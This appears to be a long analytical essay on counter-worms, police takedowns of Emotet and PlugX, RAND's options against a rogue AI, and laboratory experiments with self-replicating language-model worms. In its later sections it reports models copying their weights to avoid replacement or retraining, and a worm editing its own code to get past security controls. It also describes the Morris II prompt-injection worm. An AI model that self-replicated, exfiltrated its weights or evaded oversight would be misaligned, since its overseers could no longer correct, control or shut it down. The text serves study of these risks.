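On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows and released a patch. A worm called Blaster began using the flaw 26 days later. About a week after that, somebody released a second worm, which antivirus firms named Welchia or Nachi. It broke in through the same flaw, removed any copy of Blaster it found, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*). Welchia's author also programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

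Welchia nevertheless did a lot of damage. Before attacking an address, it sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is there. The pings from all the infected machines clogged their shared networks. Some administrators shut down parts of their networks to get rid of the worm. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Its repairs were unreliable too. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that the worm installed the patch improperly. Welchia also used an older flaw in Microsoft's web server software but did not patch it. One of its files had the same name as a genuine Windows file, so an owner checking for infection could easily overlook it.

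The growth equation suggests that heavy traffic is hard to avoid. Suppose a counter-worm scans as fast as the original worm and can enter both clean and infected machines. Its share of the vulnerable machines then grows as the original's did. If it starts from one machine a week after the original, it reaches half of the machines a week after the original did. Every machine it takes over keeps scanning, so total traffic doesn't fall until the counter-worm shuts itself down. Releasing it from thousands of machines at once would save time but not reduce peak traffic.

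A counter-worm infects far fewer machines if the original worm patches the vulnerability it used. Each worm can then infect only machines that neither has reached, and since both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. If the original had infected 1,000 machines when the counter-worm had infected one, the counter-worm would end up with about 0.1 percent of the total. Welchia could infect machines that already had Blaster only because Blaster left the vulnerability unpatched.

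Welchia's author couldn't control the worm after releasing it, and a built-in end date stops only the copies that contain it. In 2004, DShield's *port 135 spikes, Lovegate, Welchia.K, Mailbag, Unix Security* described a new version, Welchia.K. The letter K suggests it was about the eleventh.

### Hajime

Hajime appeared in October 2016 and spread to many of the same routers, cameras and similar devices as Mirai. It had no code for attacking other systems. On each device it blocked four ports that Mirai and other malware used to get in, and about every ten minutes it displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". The security firm Kaspersky estimated that Hajime had infected up to 300,000 devices, according to Security Affairs.

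Hajime's author kept much better control of the worm than Welchia's author had. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* describes how Hajime received commands through a public peer-to-peer network and regularly gained new exploits. Each device accepted only messages signed with the author's key, so a criminal who captured a copy could not take over the others. But it also meant nobody except the author could shut Hajime down. Symantec pointed out that Hajime installed a back door, and that the author could have turned the devices into a massive botnet after a change of mind.

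The protection was also temporary. Hajime ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it and opened the ports again. Mirai also closed the ports it entered through, so whichever worm arrived first after a restart took over the device. Samuels (2017) wrote for IBM that Hajime had undoubtedly helped in the fight against Mirai. This is plausible, because Mirai could not enter a device that Hajime had infected, but it's hard to tell how many of those devices Mirai would otherwise have infected.

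Wifatch, another vigilante program, which Symantec observed in 2014 and 2015, tried to secure devices much as Hajime did. In 2017, the vigilante program BrickerBot instead disabled insecure devices so that nobody could use them for attacks.

### The arguments for and against counter-worms

The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev collected the objections to "good" viruses in 1994, nine years before Welchia. If a virus turns out to have a bug, whoever released it cannot call it back. It uses other people's computing time and alters their machines without permission, and neither users nor antivirus programs can easily tell it from a harmful one. Bontchev also argued that an ordinary program can do almost any useful job a virus could, without copying itself. Welchia is good evidence for most of these objections.

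Good intentions are also a weak legal defence. The Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers without permission but did not have to prove he meant to do harm.

Consent also matters for practical reasons. Someone who releases a counter-worm doesn't know what each machine is for or what else runs on it, so they can't test a patch first or leave a hospital scanner alone.

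An insecure machine harms people other than its owner. The owner of a camera used in an attack may never notice and has little reason to fix it. Asking owners to act has a poor record, as the slow clean-up of Conficker showed. This is a serious argument for sometimes acting without the owner's consent, but it does not show that the remedy has to copy itself. Self-copying causes both the traffic that counter-worms generate and the loss of control over them.

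### Emotet: removal through the botnet's own updates

Police have since found a way to remove malware from other people's machines without a counter-worm. The Emotet botnet, which spread by email and installed other criminals' malware, had its machines contact its servers about every fifteen minutes. By January 2021 police in several countries had access to some of those servers. The Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) explains what they did:

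1. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on a server with a file of their own.
2. Infected machines downloaded this file as a routine update.
3. The file changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with a list of police servers.
4. From then on, the machines contacted the police, who recorded their addresses, and the operators could no longer reach them.

On 25 April the police program stopped Emotet from running and from starting again. Bertram (2022), a Frankfurt prosecutor who worked on cybercrime, says in the talk *Gefangen im Netz* that the criminals' program file stayed on each machine in quarantine. The operation did not remove any ransomware or password-stealing program that Emotet had already installed.

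Estimates of how many machines the Emotet removal cleaned differ twentyfold. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) mentions roughly one million remaining infections on the day of the removal. Bertram says that more than 50,000 systems had been contacting the police servers. The lower figure is more credible as a count of machines cleaned, because it comes from the servers the police used. The million may come from the 1.6 million addresses that police found in Emotet's records, but those records covered almost ten months, during which many machines would have changed address or been cleaned. In the United States, the police file had reached only about 2,000 computers by 19 February, although the records contained over 45,000 American addresses. To receive the file, a machine had to be switched on and contact the right server.

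The American legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which allows one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country if they are in at least five judicial districts. Foreign police had planted the file, but the FBI asked for warrants in case a court considered the operation joint. The February warrant covered cutting the machines off from the botnet, and WaterISAC noted some uncertainty about whether the April removal included American machines. Also in April, the Justice Department (2021) used the rule again to remove web shells, small programs that hackers had left on Microsoft mail servers so that they could return.

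German prosecutors had no specific rule for such a case. Bertram describes a "hybrid" court order that combined powers to seize evidence and to use technical means, and that also covered systems discovered later. Critics argued that the federal police had probably exceeded their powers, even if the result was welcome. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the security firm Malwarebytes also found it awkward for police to distribute code through a botnet. A government bill that reached the Bundestag in 2026 would give the federal police explicit powers to stop cyberattacks. The think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for giving several agencies overlapping powers without fixing known weaknesses in how Germany organises its cyber defence.

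### PlugX: a botnet for seven dollars

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers that hackers have used for more than 15 years. One version also copies itself to USB sticks and from there to other Windows computers. The Justice Department attributes it to Mustang Panda, a group of hackers paid by the Chinese government. Every copy contacted the same IP address, which the hackers had stopped using by September 2023. The French security firm Sekoia then obtained the address for $7.

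*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted Sekoia's sinkhole over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so on a typical day. PlugX could not reliably check who was sending it commands, so anyone else with $7 could have taken over the infected machines.

Sekoia's researchers found two ways to clean infected computers. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the server could trigger with one reply, but infected USB sticks would stay infected and could bring the worm back. The server could also send a program that cleaned both the computer and any USB stick plugged in at that moment. This program would have to move and delete files on people's drives, and Aimé and Meslay considered it "very intrusive".

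Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to remove the worm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for the records of their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing it, and ten went ahead. Those ten sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 IP addresses, nearly 11 per address. Some of the repeats must have gone to different machines that shared an address, and some probably went to machines that had been reinfected from USB sticks.

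The FBI used PlugX's self-delete command after testing that it did not affect legitimate files. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* relies on Rule 41, as in the Emotet case. The FBI worked through a server that French police could access. It first had each infected machine report its IP address so that it could send the command only to machines in the United States. It obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but as with Conficker, such counts overstate the number of infected machines because a machine's address can change.

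The owners learned of this only afterwards, through their Internet providers. The FBI had asked the court for secrecy because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware.

### Why the malware accepted the police's commands

All of these removals depended on the malware accepting commands from whoever controlled its command channel. PlugX was the easiest case because it used one fixed address and no digital signatures. Emotet encrypted its traffic, but police controlled servers that the infected machines trusted, so they could use the normal update process.

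The same method fails against better-designed malware. The Conficker Working Group couldn't command the worm to delete itself, because Conficker ran only programs signed with its author's secret key. Hajime had the same protection. Police could remove such a worm through its command channel only if they obtained the key, most likely by finding the author. The Morris worm and Slammer had no command channel to capture.

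A rogue AI would be a difficult target for the same reason. Police would have no command to send it unless its developers had built in one that still worked.

### Digital vermin and hunter-killer AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers what a government could do about a rogue AI that has spread, or will soon spread, around the world and threatens people on a massive scale. It covers only measures that the United States could take quickly, by itself and with worldwide effect. This leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating particular networks, which may well be essential parts of a wider strategy.

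Two of the options are in effect counter-worms. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to rewrite themselves to survive in new surroundings. A hunter-killer AI would spread in the same way but would search for and delete copies of the rogue AI.

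Vermeer doubts that vermin could adapt fast enough to survive against a highly capable AI. The hunter-killer would be difficult to control. It might need as much independence as the unconstrained AI it was trying to defeat, and restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose. However, its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer rates such tools as relatively more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

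The history of counter-worms supports the doubts about side effects more than the doubts about control. Welchia had simple instructions and was apparently meant to help, but it still clogged networks. Digital vermin would also have to spread very widely, and they would deliberately use up computing power on every machine they reached. Neither Welchia nor Hajime chose its own methods, so they are not evidence about whether a hunter-killer AI would stay under control.

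Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but worries that the rogue AI could find and exploit it. The record is more encouraging here, because Conficker and Hajime showed that a worm can check for signed orders without revealing the key needed to sign them. The AI could still steal the key, or keep the shutdown order from reaching machines it controlled. A bigger problem may be that vermin rewrite themselves, so a later version might lack the check.

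Both tools would also have to break into machines that the rogue AI already controlled. Vermeer assumes they could, and mentions only in a footnote that the AI might have protected those machines. That possibility seems to deserve more weight, because Mirai and Hajime each locked the other out by blocking a few ports, and an AI able to break into computers could presumably also patch them.

### Shutting down the Internet

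The purpose of a shutdown would be to stop a rogue AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to carry out a shutdown.

Internet networks exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, most of the Internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of those providers to do this, but most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

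Disabling the domain name system looks easier because it depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would still work for about a day. People also need domain names far more than an AI does, since an AI could store and use the numerical addresses instead.

The third way is to disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would still carry some. Any of these shutdowns would seriously harm hospitals, banks and other services. None would remove the AI from the machines it was on, so people would still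 have to do that, without the Internet.

Counter-worms don't show how a global Internet shutdown would go, but other outbreaks give some evidence. Sites that disconnected in 1988 to avoid the Morris worm missed warnings and patches. During WannaCry, hospital staff relied on WhatsApp, which a global shutdown would have cut off. Some registries refused to block Conficker's domain names without a court order, even though that was a far smaller request than shutting down the Internet. Individual sites that disconnected completely did keep the Morris worm out, so isolating one network may still be worthwhile even if a global shutdown is unlikely to work.

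### An electromagnetic pulse

The last option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer gives four reasons why this option would probably fail or make matters worse.

Nobody can predict how much equipment the pulse would destroy. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. Each explosion's pulse is near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The damage to power grids might hurt people more than the AI, which could have backups or shielded machines. The explosions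 would also look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind.

Worms show how hard it can be to establish who is behind an attack, though they offer no evidence about electromagnetic pulses. Nobody has publicly proved who wrote Conficker, for example. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know where the attack came from before choosing a response. A government that mistook a human attack for one by a rogue AI might disable much of the world's electronics without stopping the people responsible.

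## Experiments with worms and self-copying programs driven by language models

Vermeer's paper assumes an AI that has already spread around the world or soon will. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much of this spreading current models can do, nearly always in closed laboratories and against machines with planted weaknesses.

### What each kind of program copies

News reports tend to call all of these programs AI worms, although they copy different things. A prompt worm is a text instruction that makes AI applications pass the same instruction on to others, while the models that act on it stay where they are. A model can also copy its own or another model's weights to a second computer and start the copy there. An AI worm in the narrower sense uses a model to choose its attacks, whether or not it copies the model along with itself.

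| | Prompt worm | Copied weights | AI worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What travels | A passage of text | A model, often many gigabytes, and the software that runs it | An attack program, sometimes with a model |
| What it needs at the next stop | An AI application that reads the text and can send messages | Access to a computer powerful enough to run the model | A weakness that the model can find and exploit |
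| Where the model runs | In the victims' own AI applications | On the new computer | On a captured machine or with an AI provider |
| Who could cut off the model | The company behind the application | Whoever controls the new computer | The owner of the captured machine, or the provider |

A model that breaks into a computer and then installs itself there fits both of the last two columns. Malware such as PROMPTFLUX, which used a model only to rewrite its own code, fits none of the columns.

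*Personality Self-Replicators* describes an in-between case, an AI agent that copies its personality but not the model's weights. An agent's instructions and memories can fit in a few small text files. The agent could copy these to a rented computer and continue running there with the same commercial model. This is much easier than moving the weights, but the company that runs the model could still close the agent's account.

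### Morris II

In March 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a prompt worm they named Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It exploited a general weakness in language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as one stream of text, so it can treat part of the material as an instruction.

The researchers tested the worm, Morris II, on email assistants they had built themselves. When such an assistant drafts a reply, it searches earlier messages for relevant facts. If one of those messages contains the worm, the model may follow its instructions and include the same text in the reply. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply and may retrieve it when drafting another message, so the worm can spread without anyone opening an attachment. Morris II sent spam and extracted personal details from emails, and the researchers got it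 to work with three models of the time: Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

Eichin and Rochlis wanted to call Morris's program a virus because it used its host's machinery to reproduce. The description fits Morris II better, since a prompt worm has no machinery of its own. A prompt worm also copies itself less exactly than an ordinary worm, because a model may paraphrase the text and lose the part that made it spread.

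A prompt worm's spread depends on how many people use similar assistants. Suppose one recipient in ten uses such an assistant, and half of those assistants repeat the text. Each infected assistant would then have to write to more than 20 people, on average, for the outbreak to grow. That was unlikely in 2024, but both shares can rise, and some people write to far more than 20 others.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi also built a filter that caught every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 carried the worm, the filter would flag about 150 harmless messages for each infected one. An email provider would probably find that too many to block automatically.

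*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes Morris II as a precursor of a different kind of threat, because it spreads through language models or attacks them but does not use them to work out how to break into systems. Nassi and other researchers have since used "promptware" for the broader class of attacks in which planted instructions act as malware across AI applications and the tools and memories connected to them.

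### Copying with the door already open

The first experiments on copying weights did not require the model to break into another computer. In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves. The model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one with 72 billion succeeded in nine of ten. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

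The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them access to the computer. The models then had to copy files, start programs and deal with errors, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. These experiments showed that models anyone could download were able to do the copying, but they were not evidence that a model could break into a computer.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covered more of the replication process but tested its steps separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on another computer and staying there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried five leading models. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they did badly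 at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families. This score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in a share *s* of attempts has a chance of

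1 − (1 − *s*)^10

of solving the task at least once, and this reaches 50 percent when *s* is only 6.7 percent. Scores for separate steps also overstate what a model can do from start to finish. A model that completes each of four steps half the time completes all four in a row about 6 percent of the time, unless it can go back and retry the step that failed.

### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

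Palisade Research, an American non-profit organisation, tested breaking in and self-copying together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put a model on one server and told it to break into a second, where they had installed a web application with a single easy flaw. The model then had to install a working language model on the second server. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

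The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay with the companies that made them, so these models copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, from the first server to the second. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
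|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
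| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Itself | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months because the models got better at the tedious work of moving a very large model and getting it to run, rather than at hacking. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the second server in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and had a working copy in 29. The flaw was too easy to exploit for the test to measure progress in hacking.

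Air and colleagues say that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33 percent of runs. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.4 had to move a much larger model and did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent. There were also so few runs that either model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to almost 50 percent.

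Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, but it makes some models look more useful to an attacker than they were. Across all runs, including refusals, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15 percent and the largest Qwen in 7 percent. But the refusals were inconsistent and often depended on how the researchers described the task. The owner of an open-weight model can also remove its safety training altogether.

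### The three-hop chain

A worm's copies must be able to infect other machines. Palisade saved the servers where the largest Qwen model had installed itself, then launched new attacks from them on different targets. The success rate was 19 percent for the first hop, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If these rates applied to one uninterrupted chain, all three hops would succeed about once in 900 attempts. Each hop had a different target, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the copies were worse.

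The researchers then tried an uninterrupted chain with the 27-billion-parameter model on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, giving it one instruction at the start. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed the instruction on to that copy, which did the same to the third machine, and the third copied itself to the fourth. Each target had a different flaw. The researchers stopped the experiment after these three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

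That is about 54 minutes per hop. If every copy went on attacking and always succeeded, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes, somewhat faster than the 1.2 hours that Halstead and Righetti use for WannaCry. If only a third of the attacks succeeded, and failures took as long as successes, doubling would take

54 · ln 2 / ln(4/3)

or about 130 minutes. A success rate well below one half therefore wouldn't stop a program like this from spreading, because a copy that fails can try again.

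A shortage of suitable targets would slow the spread much more. Each machine in the chain had a processor of the kind used in AI data centres, and the researchers had told the model where to find the next one. On the open Internet, a copy would first have to find a machine that was reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Air and colleagues did not test this, but they think it is probably the main bottleneck. One successful chain is also too little evidence to estimate a success rate. With a one-in-three chance at each hop, a chain of three hops would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

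### How realistic the targets were

Outside experts mostly accepted that the copying worked but objected to the test conditions. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade concedes much of this in its paper. The targets had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated attempts and no software to detect intruders. Each application also stored login details that gave access to the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. Palisade defends the setup by arguing that the paper's main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in.

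Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed to the size of the models as an obstacle to self-replication. The largest Qwen is about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours, and a company that monitors its network should notice. One of the experts, Watkins, said something as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources.

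Air and colleagues reply that people who work with AI routinely move large models around, so transferring the weights might not look suspicious. This is a good answer for a data centre that trains AI models, though not for a hospital or an accountant's office. But most machines that can run a large model are in places like that data centre. The agents also varied how they moved the weights, and in some runs they downloaded the model, unprompted, from a public website instead of copying it from the first server. Each hop took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

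### The Toronto worm

The experiment closest to an ordinary worm took place at the University of Toronto. Guan and colleagues built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and planted at least one weakness in each. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry used. Others were mistakes such as default passwords and badly configured services. The worm started on one machine with no information about the rest of the network, and the researchers let it run for seven days without intervening. They repeated this 15 times.

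On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but that percentage comes from dividing by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The network had 33 machines, so the correct share is 70 percent.

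The worm's language model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that ran on a single data-centre processor. It found the weakness in 82 percent of attempts, but only 44 percent of attempts to exploit one succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. The worm could still spread after a failure because another copy could try again with a different approach. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 69 percent of the time with two attempts and 82 percent with three. They were not fully independent, because some machines were much harder to exploit than others, and the spread slowed as the harder ones were left.

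Lie, one of the experts in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, pointed out that earlier worms could only follow the instructions in their design. The Morris worm, for instance, had an exploit that failed on one make of computer, and no copy ever repaired it. The Toronto worm, by contrast, had no fixed list of exploits and wrote its attacks for each machine.

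The worm succeeded at similar rates against configuration mistakes (55 percent) and published flaws (52 percent) when each machine counts equally. Both rates are higher than the 44 percent across all attempts because the worm attempted hard machines more often. An ordinary worm can guess default passwords, as Mirai did, but many configuration mistakes are specific to one network, so nobody can write an exploit for them in advance. Software updates don't remove these mistakes either.

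The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about the flaws, and it took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent. It did not discover the flaws itself, and for two of the three, the material it retrieved included published instructions for exploiting them. But such instructions are usually public long before most machines have the patch.

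In several runs the agent changed its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. These changes sometimes got it past security controls on the machine. Because a worm that edits its own code might also produce false records, the researchers checked each machine from outside before counting it as infected. For the same reason, they put the containment barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

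### What the Toronto test left out

The worm was meant to use only computing power it had captured. Once it controlled a machine with a powerful processor, it would run its language model there and process requests from copies on weaker machines. One powerful machine could support many copies, so a shortage of such machines would limit the worm's spread less than in Palisade's chain, where every copy needed its own.

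The main runs did not test whether the worm could install its own language model on captured machines. The researchers had only 30 suitable processors for 15 networks, so all copies of the worm used a shared pool. In a separate test on machines with such processors, the worm installed its model in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69 percent. No week-long run combined spreading with installing the model. The worm also began with access to a language model, on the assumption that it had already captured some machines elsewhere. Guan and colleagues say that it might have spread more slowly without the pool.

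Even with the pool, the worm spread slowly compared with earlier worms. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of 38 hours. Growth was roughly linear at first, rather than exponential as in the logistic model, so each additional copy did little to speed up the spread. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether the same would happen on the Internet.

The researchers had also done much of the work in advance. The model often failed when it had to install the worm by itself, so they wrote tools for the routine parts, and with these it succeeded on 88 percent of the machines it controlled. They added software that tracked what the model had tried and supplied relevant information. They believe small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked knowledge, which such software can provide. This is plausible, but it means that someone who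 merely downloaded the same model, without the carefully built system around it, would not get these results. The researchers have kept the worm's code and many details private.

The most serious limitation is that the network was undefended, with no antivirus software, no active firewall and no staff who might notice the worm. Every machine was vulnerable, while a real worm has to find the vulnerable machines among many that are not. The researchers also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation, and adds that ordinary measures such as isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords still interrupt the spread.

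The absence of defenders probably inflated the number of machines the worm captured, perhaps greatly. It matters less to the finding that a small, freely available model can work out different attacks for different machines, because the difficulty of doing that comes from the machines themselves.

### Cheap devices

A self-copying model that needs a data-centre processor can run in relatively few places. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for Anthropic, asked whether one could run on cheap household devices instead. They published their results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

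One experiment tested whether cheap consumer hardware was good enough to run a language model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, a 500-token plan would take over 20 minutes. A second copy of the model would need another 15 boxes.

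The other experiment tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers planted the worm on one computer and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to each and get a model running there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

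The model that completed the task was large, and the experiment with real television boxes did not involve spreading, so no small model has spread by itself across small devices, even in the laboratory. Saxton quotes the researchers' statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The devices in the spreading test also required no login. For this reason, the researchers call their results an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", since the researchers had left the machines open, started the programs themselves and told them to spread.

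Kurtzer is right that the headline goes further than the evidence. But the open machines are more realistic than they sound, because the devices that Mirai captured had default passwords, which protect little better than none. The more important result may be that a model with 9 billion parameters could deal with unfamiliar hardware. It got a language model running on eight of nine types of device, whereas someone writing an ordinary worm has to prepare a version for each type.

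The small models also did better when they could leave notes for later copies, so that what one copy learned by trial and error could help the next without anybody editing the code. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Germs and earlier worms could not pass on lessons in this way. A germ passes on only its genes, and copies of the Morris worm inherited none of the information their parent copies had gathered.

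Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on such devices would be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point. If it doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to a million in 60 days, provided that nobody removed copies and suitable devices did not run out, whereas Slammer would have needed only minutes. Defenders would have far more time than with any of the famous worms, but owners of television boxes rarely know when something is wrong with the boxes, which are also hard to clean, as the BadBox 2.0 case has shown.

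The researchers also forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. The forecast refers to the ability GLM-5.2 showed in the simplified test, so a small model could match it on time and still fail on devices that require a password. Five trials are also too few to measure that ability precisely, since four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 40 and 95 percent.

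Very small models are much further from this. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, but it illustrates how unreliable a model that fits easily on such hardware can be.

### Ability and inclination

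In all of these experiments, people told the program to spread. The results measure whether a model can copy itself if it tries, not whether it would try. Air and colleagues call these capability and propensity, and measured only capability.

Kurtzer's complaint about the instructions is a strong objection to treating the experiments as evidence that AI systems are about to escape. But it doesn't apply to the worry that a person will release an AI worm, because that person would give the instruction. Watkins considers human attackers who use AI the more immediate concern.

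Air and colleagues summarise some evidence from other research on whether models are inclined to copy themselves. In a 2025 study by Boxuan Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves when they had access to a group of servers and came under operational pressure. One such pressure was a heavy workload. Starting more copies is a normal way to handle a heavy workload, so a model that makes too many may simply be doing its job badly.

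In two studies from 2024, models tried to copy their own weights, which is closer to what people fear. Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy theirs to another server after learning that they were due to be replaced. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that described a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they gave it an apparent opportunity to copy its weights out of the company, it took it in 35 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

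The researchers had designed these artificial situations to provoke such behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the success rate of models asked to do so had risen from 5 to 60 percent since 2023. The lack of spontaneous attempts in tests is weak evidence that future models will not make them, particularly if those models can tell when they are being tested.

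In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a theoretical reason to expect the inclination to appear. An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources, so it may come to seek both without anybody asking it to. Air and colleagues think this argument has become more relevant because AI companies now train their models to work alone on longer and longer tasks. The Toronto worm is a small example of the general pattern. Its makers told it to spread, and it edited its own code when that helped, although they had not told it to. This is evidence that a model can find unplanned means to a goal, though the goal still came from people.

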